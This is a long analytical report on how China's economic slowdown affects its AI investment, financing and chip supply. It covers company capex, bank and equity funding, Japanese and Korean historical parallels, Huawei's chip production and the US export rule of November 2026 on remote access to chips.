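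Household demand was weak in 2026. Citi reports that consumer confidence has been negative for more than four years and that retail sales shrank in May for the first time since the pandemic. According to Lubin, private consumption was about 40% of GDP in both 2005 and 2025. AI has created some new consumer demand, and retail sales of smart wearable devices rose more than 70% in the first three quarters, 高 reports. But total retail sales barely grew over the summer.

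The imbalance may last because the AI boom makes support for households less politically urgent. Citi and Macquarie both expect no large stimulus while growth stays near the target, and the boom helps keep it there.

Those who favour automation reply that China will soon have too few workers. Goldman Sachs expects the working-age population to shrink by as much as a quarter over 25 years, or about 1.1% a year. A robot that replaces a retiring welder puts nobody out of work, and without it the factory would have to produce less. Yu Jie, a China specialist at Chatham House, said in the same discussion that factories in southern China already lacked highly skilled workers, while many graduates wanted office jobs that had disappeared when the property and internet booms ended.

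The argument that robots can offset a shrinking workforce is stronger for the 2030s than for now. Goldman put youth unemployment at around 15% in 2025, so China does not yet have a general labour shortage. Robots can replace the output of retired workers, but retirees can buy that output only if they have income from pensions, savings or family. Rhodium doubts that the state will redistribute much of the gains from automation, because China relies heavily on value-added tax, which falls mainly on consumption.

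### Productivity gains and "AI Plus"

In 2025, Goldman estimated that generative AI would add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to China's annual growth by 2030, up from 0.1 in its earlier forecast. It raised the estimate because it expected Chinese firms to adopt AI sooner after DeepSeek released a cheap model. Goldman expected more than 30% adoption by 2030 and a total gain of about 8% of GDP over ten years, compared with 15% in the United States. The projected gain is smaller in China because farming, manufacturing and construction trades account for about half of jobs there, compared with 19% in the United States, and generative AI automates physical work less easily.

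An 8% gain over ten years averages about 0.8 points a year, so most of it would have to come after 2030. If labour earns 60% of national income, a workforce that shrinks by 1.1% a year lowers growth by about 0.7 points. AI would then roughly offset ageing and leave little growth to replace what property provided. The gain could be larger, because Goldman's estimate came before AI agents spread widely and covered generative AI, not robots that can do physical work. But Goldman considered the pace of adoption too uncertain to raise its forecast for actual growth.

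Lu Zhe cites an estimate that AI could raise China's potential growth rate by 3.5 percentage points by 2035, more than ten times Goldman's estimate for 2030. But he attributes the figure only to "some institutions" and does not explain the calculation, so it is weak evidence.

Beijing hopes to speed up these gains with "AI Plus", its policy of spreading AI through industry, services and government. James Kynge, another Chatham House researcher, said the target in the current five-year plan is for AI to reach 90% of six sectors. He argued that this could change China's whole growth model. He also said 67% of industrial enterprises were already using AI agents.

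The official results vary enormously:

| Measure of AI use in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| "Penetration" in key industries, according to the planning agency | over 80% |
| Use in key manufacturing tasks, first half of the year | 34.2% |
| Larger manufacturers using large AI models to change their business | 10.6% |

The first figure comes from Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), which does not define penetration, so a factory with a single camera that checks for faulty parts might count. 刘's *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (2026) takes the other two from a report by a state industrial research centre. These two are more informative because they specify what firms use AI for. The 10.6% is also hard to reconcile with Kynge's 67%, since most AI agents run on large models.

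AI use in key manufacturing tasks was 5.5 percentage points higher than the year before. At that pace, it would take about ten more years to reach the official target of 90%, though that target covers other sectors and may use a looser measure. None of these figures measures how much more a worker produces with AI, which is what matters for growth.

The government has set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where firms can test AI and share computing power, models and data. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that China also has more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, which use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. In the same article, Yang Chao, a researcher at a think tank under China's cabinet, said the models were not the main obstacle to wider use in manufacturing. Factories need very reliable systems and suitable data,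 and because production lines differ, adapting AI to each one costs money. Yang therefore expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure.

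## Would slower growth leave less money for frontier AI?

Slower growth alone would only slightly reduce the money available for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2026, Chinese companies are roughly doubling their AI investment even though retail sales have barely grown. Their budgets depend much more on what share of the economy goes to AI than on how fast the economy grows. That share increasingly depends on bank loans and stock sales, because the big companies are spending more on AI than their own cash can cover. A financial crisis could therefore do far more damage than several years of slow growth.

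### How much does China invest in AI?

Ji reported that Lu Ting of Nomura estimated in June 2026 that China invests just over a trillion yuan ($148 billion) a year in AI, which as a share of the economy is about one-third of the American figure. That ratio is plausible. A trillion yuan is about 0.7% of China's GDP, which should reach roughly 148 trillion yuan in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment within the United States at $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP.

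The gap between the largest companies is wider. In mid-2026 Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $750 billion on capital expenditure (capex) that year, and Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu about $100 billion, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Capex is a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

Later estimates are closer to six to one. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, forecasts Chinese capital spending on AI of 932 billion yuan this year, including Huawei and the state telecom companies. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports a similar forecast from the rating agency Moody's.

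| Forecast for 2026 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, four Chinese and five American companies | about $100bn | over $750bn | 7.5 |
| Moody's, leading technology companies | about $140bn | over $785bn | 5.6 |
| Rhodium Group, AI infrastructure | $139bn | about $800bn | 5.8 |

The change comes partly from counting different companies and partly from Chinese companies planning to spend more. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest just over $70 billion in 2026, an amount ByteDance alone may now spend.

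Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power because building a data centre costs much less in China. The International Energy Agency, cited by Moody's, put data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 28 gigawatts in China and 52 in the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 Chinese sites and puts total capacity at just over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. It also finds that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

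On either count China has about half of the American capacity, a much smaller gap than in spending. But gigawatts measure electricity, and many data centres hold ordinary servers rather than AI chips. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, a five-to-one ratio that is fairly close to the gap in spending.

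### What would two points less growth cost?

If China's economy grew by 2.5% a year for five years instead of 4.5%, its GDP would end up about 9% smaller, since (1.025 / 1.045)⁵ ≈ 0.91. If AI spending stayed the same share of GDP, it would also be about 9% smaller.

AI spending is growing so fast that it would soon make up a 9% shortfall. The delay in years is roughly ln(1 / 0.91) / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate of AI spending. Rhodium Group puts that rate at 33% in 2025 and forecasts 103% in 2026 and 39% in 2027.

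| Yearly growth of AI spending | Delay from a 9% smaller budget |
|---|---|
| 103% | under 2 months |
| 39% | 3.5 months |
| 33% | 4 months |
| 10% | 12 months |

The 103% rate can't last for five years, so three or four months is a more sensible estimate than two. If growth in AI spending slows to 10% a year, as in the last row, the same shortfall takes a full year to make up.

A small change in AI's share of GDP matters more than the lost growth. After five years, a 0.7% share would be worth about 1.29 trillion yuan in today's prices with 4.5% annual growth, and 1.17 trillion with 2.5% growth. Raising the share to 0.77% would make up for the slower growth. Raising it to 1.0% would bring the total to 1.67 trillion yuan, about 30% more than a 0.7% share of the faster-growing economy.

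China's share has recently changed by much more than that. By Rhodium's figures, it rose from about 0.33% of GDP in 2025 to 0.63% in 2026, and Rhodium's forecast for 2027 implies about 0.8%. Even at 1.0%, China would devote little more than half as much of its economy to AI as the United States does now. But the calculation assumes that slow growth does not affect the share. Whether it does depends on where the money comes from.

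### Advertising, shopping and games

Rhodium Group argues that the slowdown threatens the profits that pay for most Chinese AI, because online shopping and advertising depend on household spending.

Slower growth does threaten funding for frontier AI, but the effect has hardly shown up in company results so far. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's advertising revenue rose 19% and its revenue from games in China rose 11%, according to *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026). Tencent attributes the advertising growth partly to better AI targeting, and reports that makers of consumer goods and local service businesses spent more on its platforms. Weak demand may even raise advertising revenue for a while, if sellers have to advertise more to reach reluctant customers.

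A rough calculation suggests that a flat year would have mattered little to Tencent. Its total revenue grew 8% to 207 billion yuan. Without that growth, revenue would have been about 15 billion yuan lower. At Tencent's gross margin of 56%, gross profit would have been almost 9 billion yuan lower, which is about a tenth of its capex in the quarter.

| Company | Latest capex | Change on a year earlier | Free cash flow |
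|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, third quarter of 2026 | 50.5bn yuan | +60% | −34.5bn yuan |
| Tencent, third quarter of 2026 | 81.4bn yuan | +527% | −69.1bn yuan |
| ByteDance, plan for 2026 | up to $70bn | more than doubled | n/a |

The Alibaba figures come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and ByteDance's plan from 丁 (2026), *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Tencent's 527% figure exaggerates the trend because a chip shortage held down its spending in 2025. Over the first nine months of 2026, its capex was 166 billion yuan, up 179%. Higher equipment prices also account for some of the increase. Alibaba cites rising component prices as one reason for its higher capex, and Tencent's president expects similar equipment to be much cheaper in 2028, according to 郑 (2026), *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*.

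ByteDance depends least on Chinese consumers. More than 30% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from abroad, mostly from TikTok, up from about 25% in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Total revenue rose about 30% in that half, but net profit fell slightly, to $20 billion, because of AI spending, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The economy still affects ByteDance's plans. 丁 reports that it may raise AI spending to $100 billion in 2027 if economic and business conditions stay good.

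Cloud income has also grown. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the third quarter, with an operating margin of about 14%, better than investors had expected. In 2025 Reuters' *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* cited forecasts of a 9% margin for Alibaba's cloud unit in 2027. It argued that price wars and slow adoption by businesses would keep Chinese profits low, which would hold down AI budgets and so keep Chinese models behind. Alibaba has since reorganised its reporting, so the two margins may not be exactly comparable, but the cycle that Reuters described has at least weakened.

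AI spending itself has drained the companies' cash. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which is the cash left from running their businesses after paying for investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba and Tencent then ran a combined deficit of more than 100 billion yuan in the third quarter.

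Rhodium Group found that revenue from China's AI models equals less than 8% of the year's AI capex (reported in Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). The models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic report. The 8% figure leaves out what cloud companies earn by renting chips to other firms, so it makes the business look worse than it is. Still, the companies need outside money, and the slowdown gives lenders and investors reasons both to fund them and to hold back.

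### Banks with too few good borrowers

Slow growth can make it easier for a company that banks trust to borrow. In the first half of 2026, Asia's loan market had its weakest six months in 16 years. When ByteDance asked for about $20 billion, banks offered more than $30 billion. ByteDance decided to borrow $29.6 billion at 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark dollar rate, down from 0.85 points on its previous offshore loan, according to 丁.

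The lower margin saves ByteDance about $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of its $70 billion budget. The extra $9.6 billion matters far more. But the loan is in dollars, and Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated it, so it is evidence of banks' willingness to lend to ByteDance rather than of cheap credit inside China.

Credit in China is cheap, but it goes mainly to borrowers other than AI start-ups. Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) finds that banks struggle to attract borrowers willing to pay more than 3% interest. State-owned firms, which can press banks for low rates, are taking a growing share of loans, while private firms' share is shrinking. This helps the state telecom companies build data centres but does little for a private start-up with no land or buildings to pledge as collateral.

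Chinese lending has shifted somewhat towards technology. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms grew 21.2% in 2024 to 3.27 trillion yuan, 14 percentage points faster than other lending, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. However, few of those firms train large models.

Low rates also hurt the lenders. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes a collapse in banks' interest margins over the past decade to official pressure to lend cheaply to local governments and struggling state firms. Banks that earn very little on good loans can't absorb many bad ones. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) found that Chinese lenders avoid risk by funding large, established companies and postponing losses in overbuilt industries, although Beijing wants them to back small and new companies. The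 slowdown has therefore probably made borrowing easier for ByteDance and Tencent but harder for young AI labs.

### Savings looking for a new home

Now that flats are losing value, shares in technology companies are one of the few alternatives for household savings. By October 2026 AI companies made up 42% of the market value of Chinese shares and 57% of trading, according to Goldman Sachs figures in ChinaTechNews' *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026). It is unclear how much of the money invested in these companies would once have gone into housing.

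Firms, including AI companies, raised $98.1 billion in Hong Kong in 2026 through listings and other share sales, the most since 2021, according to China Money Network's *China Market Weakness Puts Hong Kong’s Biggest Stock Listings Underwater* (2026). Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares in August and promised to spend all of the proceeds on AI. The proceeds would cover about six months of cash deficits at the third-quarter rate.

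Raising money by selling shares has since become harder. By late November the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen 43% from its level in late July, Stan reports. Eight of the year's ten largest Hong Kong listings were trading below their offer price. Alibaba's shares had fallen more than 22% since August, so it would have to sell at least 28% more shares to raise the same sum again.

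Investors quoted by China Money Network blame a worldwide sell-off in technology shares and the large supply of new shares. Anthropic, which is listing in the United States, is also competing for the same money. None of these causes is the Chinese slowdown. In late November, China's cabinet set off a rally by pledging to support the market, but it also promised stricter checks on new listings and a crackdown on "pseudo-tech" firms. One fund manager expected companies to keep listing in 2027, but at lower prices.

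Private investors have been less cautious about start-ups than the slowdown might suggest, at least about the leading ones. Private AI investment in China was $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stan. But funding for Chinese AI start-ups tripled to $16 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to the South China Morning Post. The two sources may define AI firms differently, but the jump is too large for that to explain all of it. In May, Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) described start-ups running several funding rounds at once as valuations soared.

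DeepSeek raised about 155 billion yuan in two rounds, the second while share prices were falling in the autumn. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless says that DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models". State money covers part of the shortfall. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in Chinese AI, which reduces the harm when private investors are cautious but gives officials more say in what companies build.

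### Less from cities, more from Beijing

Lost land revenue has reduced some state support for companies. In 2024, the number of new government guidance funds fell by 32% and the capital pledged to them by 37%, according to the Lowy Institute, and grants to companies fell too. The institute attributes this partly to tight budgets and partly to Beijing's efforts to align local funds with national priorities. The cuts matter for robot makers and small AI firms, but much less for frontier AI, because its leading developers get little money from cities.

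Central government support for AI has moved the other way, through national funds and the plan to build computing networks as economic stimulus. But Goldman Sachs expects China's broadly defined fiscal deficit to narrow by 1.4% of GDP in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI stock-market struggles are a warning* (2026). The government is reducing demand in the economy while it builds data centres, and AI's political priority has therefore meant a larger share of a tighter budget so far.

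Rhodium Group expects that even more aggressive state investment would go mostly to chips rather than to the labs that train frontier models. So even if state money fully replaced the private money lost in a slowdown, model developers would have less funding, while chipmakers and telecom companies would have more.

### What a financial crisis would change

The calculation assumes a constant share of GDP, which would not hold in a crisis. Lenders and investors would pull back at the same time, and companies that spend more cash than they earn would have to postpone whatever spending they could, which is much easier to do with data centres than with wages.

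If GDP ended up 9% smaller, as before, but AI's share also fell back from 0.63% to its 2025 level of 0.33%, spending would be about 52% lower than with steady growth and a steady share. At 39% growth a year, AI companies would need more than two years to make up the loss, instead of three and a half months. This assumes that investors return as soon as the crisis ends.

The largest companies could keep spending for some time. Moody's thinks Chinese and American technology giants have enough cash to absorb 12 to 24 months of heavy spending without much damage to their credit. That is not a wide margin, since Tencent expects its cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027, and 饶 reports that Alibaba does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028, at least 19 months away. Tencent has also signed long-term contracts for computing power, so it could not cut all of its spending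 quickly.

Smaller firms would run out of money sooner. Zhipu spent more than four times its revenue on research in 2025 and relies on selling shares. DeepSeek has just raised enough to be safer for a while. ByteDance's weakness is instead that foreign banks could decline to renew its large loan, which runs for three years and can be extended to five at most.

The autumn of 2026 offers partial evidence of how a stock market fall affects AI spending. By late October, mainland Chinese shares had lost about $2.4 trillion in value since May, yet Tencent did not lower its spending plans in November. Alibaba warned that it might cut its long-term investment, but it blamed changing rules on access to computing power, not the share price. The evidence is only partial because banks were still lending and several companies had raised money before share prices fell. Companies would find it much harder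 to survive a fall in share prices combined with a credit crunch.

China's government could prevent the worst of a credit crunch by ordering state banks to keep lending, but unfinished flats, local government debts and smaller banks would also need its support. It might well protect AI ahead of most industries, though chip factories and state telecom companies would have higher priority than a private lab.

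### Does weak demand bar China from leading?

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, economists at Stanford University, think the problem goes beyond budgets. They argue that industrial revolutions need strong demand as well as inventions. High American wages give employers a reason to automate, and rich customers pay for the results, which finances the next round of invention. In their account, China is stuck with weak demand, overcapacity, unemployment and falling prices, and automation does not solve any of these problems.

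Guo and Xu trace China's weak demand to party control. The state holds resources that would otherwise be household income, and steers capital to its own projects instead of open-ended discovery. They argue that this system can produce isolated successes such as DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik, but not the long series of innovations in technology and business that an industrial revolution requires. They write that "no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism". Borrowing to pay for AI and chips adds to the debt, and firms that expect a bailout waste the money.

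Their point about revenue is still well supported. American labs earn about ten times as much from their models as Chinese labs do, and that money pays for more computing power. Their other evidence is out of date. They wrote that China's leading models had between 10 and 150 million monthly users each, but Everlyn and colleagues give 345 million for ByteDance's Doubao in 2026. Prices across the Chinese economy have also stopped falling.

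An industrial revolution can happen during deflation. Prices fell for much of the period from 1873 to 1896, while steel, electric light and the telephone spread through the United States and Germany. Prices can fall because demand is weak or because factories have become more efficient, and China has had a lot of weak demand and a lot of efficiency gains.

Guo and Xu's conclusion also covers several kinds of leadership. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), rates China level with the "G7+" group of advanced economies in AI models, behind it in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, where the G7+ is dominant, and dominant itself in connected devices. China's parity in models is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak demand keeps a country from the frontier. The American lead in cloud services and applications,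 where paying customers matter most, fits that idea better. Weak demand may limit what China earns from AI more than what its best labs can build.

The opposite view is that Beijing protects its priority industries, so the slowdown hardly affects them. The Lowy Institute takes a middle position. It expects tight budgets to make China more selective, but points out that leaders such as BYD, CATL and Huawei no longer owe their advantage mainly to subsidies and may benefit if weaker rivals lose support. It warns other countries against hoping that China's industries will collapse. Stronger AI companies could likewise gain chips and engineers if the many local data-centre operators with few customers lost their backing. But protecting the weak firms as well would use up the money. Between them, Japan and South Korea have tried both approaches.

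### Japan after 1990

Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and average growth fell from about 4% a year in the 1980s to little more than 1% in the next decade. Research spending dipped in the middle of the decade but still rose from about 2.7% of GDP in 1990 to about 2.9% in 2000 and above 3% a few years later. By this measure, Japan protected its technology from the slump, much as optimists about China expect Beijing to do.

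Japan still lost its lead in chips. Its companies made about half of the world's semiconductors by value in 1988 and about a tenth by 2019. Most Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics groups such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba, so a new factory had to compete for cash with struggling businesses elsewhere in the group. Samsung of South Korea kept building through the downturns and was the largest maker of memory chips by 1993. Alibaba and Tencent similarly fund AI with profits from shopping and games, although those businesses are still growing.

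The crash was only one of the causes. The yen had risen steeply after 1985, which made Japanese chips expensive abroad. A 1986 trade agreement with the United States restricted Japanese pricing and helped foreign competitors. Japanese firms were also slow to adapt when cheap personal computers replaced mainframes as the main market and other companies began to separate chip design from manufacturing. Deflation can't have started the decline, because sustained deflation reached Japan only in the later 1990s, after Samsung had overtaken its rivals.

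Japan's banks are the more worrying parallel. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap identified firms that paid less interest than even the safest borrower would have paid on the same debt, which suggested that a bank was keeping them in business. By the early 2000s, roughly 30% of the listed firms in their study met this test.

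These firms hurt healthy competitors, partly by selling at prices that firms without help could not match. In industries with many such firms, healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people, and productivity was lower. The problem was worse in construction, property and trade than in manufacturing, which had to compete abroad.

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap measured damage that occurs mostly among firms in the same industry, and AI labs do not compete with property developers for customers. A failing developer harms the labs indirectly, by tying up bank capital. Data centres match the study's findings more closely, because local operators that never go bankrupt can hold on to chips and undercut private cloud companies.

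### South Korea after 1997

South Korea had a shorter but much sharper crisis. In late 1997 foreign banks stopped renewing short-term dollar loans, the won lost about half its value within two months, and the country needed a rescue led by the International Monetary Fund. In 1998 GDP fell by about 5% and research spending fell by roughly 7%. A steeper fall in research spending than in GDP is what we would expect from the crisis calculation.

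It was back above its old level by 2000. Samsung strengthened its position in memory chips. The government pushed through a merger in which LG had to give up its chip business to Hyundai, and creditors had to rescue the merged company, Hynix, in 2001. Now called SK Hynix, it makes much of the advanced memory in the world's AI chips. In the early 2000s South Korea also led the world in household broadband. The country became a leader in a new technology despite a deep recession. Weak demand at home did not prevent this, because its companies could sell abroad.

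South Korea's government closed or merged weak banks, used public money to repair the others, and let Daewoo, one of the largest conglomerates, collapse in 1999. That probably helped sound firms get credit again sooner than they did in Japan. South Korea was also lucky that the cheap won made its exports more competitive just as the global technology boom of 1999 and 2000 arrived.

China is less exposed to this kind of crisis because it has large foreign reserves, controls on capital outflows, and debts mostly in its own currency. Without the pressure of a crisis, it can put off repairing its banks, as Japan did. It would also find it harder to recover through exports, because its trade surplus is already above $1 trillion and many countries are resisting its goods. Korean chipmakers could buy the world's best equipment as soon as they had the money, but Chinese AI companies cannot.

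## Do chips or money limit Chinese frontier AI, and what follows for export controls?

In late 2026, chips limit Chinese frontier AI more than money does. Chinese companies could pay for far more computing power than they can obtain, so a modest slowdown would mostly lower the price of compute in China rather than the amount used. Money could become more of a limit around 2030 if Chinese factories make many more chips and companies have to find the funds to buy them. The quality of Chinese models depends less on chips or money than the size of the chip shortage suggests.

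### A model with two limits

Usable compute is the smaller of what buyers can afford and what they can obtain:

usable compute = min(budget, obtainable chips)

Suppose China's AI companies together have a budget of 1,000 and can obtain chips worth 800, valued at the price chips would have without a shortage. They end up with 800 worth of chips. A 10% budget cut leaves 900, which still covers every chip they can get, so compute doesn't change. A 30% cut leaves 700, so compute falls by 12.5%, from 800 to 700.

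| Budget | Obtainable chips | Usable compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 900 | 800 | 800 |
| 700 | 800 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 700 | 600 | 600 |

In the last two rows, tighter export controls reduce the obtainable chips to 600. This cuts compute by a quarter, but a 30% budget cut then has no further effect. Economists say a limit binds when easing it would raise the total. Chips bind in every row except the third.

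In a real market, buyers would bid against each other and the spare 200 would go into higher prices. If they spend all 1,000 on chips worth 800, the price rises by 25%, and a start-up with a budget of 100 gets 80 units. If every company's budget falls by 10%, the price falls too and the start-up still gets 80. If only the start-up's budget falls by 10%, it gets about 73 and its rivals get the rest. A company's budget can therefore affect how many chips it gets even when total spending doesn't affect how many the country has. DeepSeek's founder may be right that his company can't afford to train the largest models, although chips are the tighter limit for China as a whole.

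### How many chips can China make?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Epoch converts both totals into H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. On that measure, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

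The tightest constraint on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch worked out Huawei's production by adding up the memory it could get from each source:

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or diverted |
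| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | diverted foreign HBM |

Half of the chips use the slower memory. These chips are suited to processing a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but not to generating an answer, which requires repeatedly fetching data from memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile this year. If Huawei then relied only on Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

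Huawei seems to have less trouble getting the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, while Ascend chips need at most 20,000. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, however, describes access to advanced processors, HBM and packaging as severely constrained. Both can be right if Huawei has enough capacity while smaller designers compete for what is left.

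Huawei makes up for some of the weakness of its chips by connecting more of them. One of its current systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 this quarter. But connecting more chips doesn't increase how many Huawei can make, and its software is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

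### Imports and overseas rental

The United States allows some sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. The following month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began reviewing licence applications for certain chips case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says licence holders have to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote use, but expresses doubt that anyone can verify this reliably inside China.

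Beijing also restricts these imports. It took several months to let Chinese companies order H200s, and then allowed orders only for specific institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. So part of the shortage is China's own choice, made to guarantee customers for its chipmakers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would then have 56%, and chips designed by internet companies would have the other 23%.

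Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that illegal diversion added between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China's compute through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent commercially. Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Before November, money probably limited this part of China's compute, because a company with a larger budget could rent more.

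ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, or roughly an eighth of the world's total. The estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Google alone has around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch also finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

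### Could Chinese companies afford more?

A rough calculation suggests that Chinese buyers could afford nearly 6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if Nvidia could sell to them freely. Rhodium Group forecasts $139 billion of Chinese spending on AI infrastructure that year, and the calculation assumes that half of it, about $70 billion, is available for processors. Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, so $70 billion would buy about 1.75 million of them. Epoch also estimates that the B300 has 6.75 times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950, which has about half the speed of an H100. Each B300 is therefore worth about 3.4 H100s.

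Huawei will make 880,000 processors this year. To use up the budget, China would need about 5 million more from other Chinese chipmakers, permitted imports and rented machines, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has accumulated. Even if only a fifth of the budget went on processors, it would still buy 2.4 million. Chip supply therefore seems to limit China well before money does, though the budget would shrink if lenders and investors withdrew.

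Chip sales and prices also fit the view that chips are a tighter limit than money. Huawei's 910C had sold out by August (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), and the rent for an H100 server near Beijing rose by almost half between June and November. If money were the tighter limit, sellers would have unsold chips and would cut their prices. Chips from minor brands do stand idle, but few frontier developers could use them. In an analysis, the Chinese magazine Caijing calls restricted access to high-end chips the most critical cost burden on China's AI data centres (cited in Huang 2026, *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*).

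### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS extended its chip controls to cover remote use as well as ownership. In May it had stated that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but a Chinese company could still rent chips owned by a Malaysian company. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

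Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the requirement applies worldwide, and also when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

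"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000, and the threshold is about 750 H100s or 220 B300s. Training a frontier model takes far more, tens of thousands of chips. BIS also adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a large system among several buildings.

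The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporters file monthly reports. Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which should help ByteDance run its apps but not train its language models.

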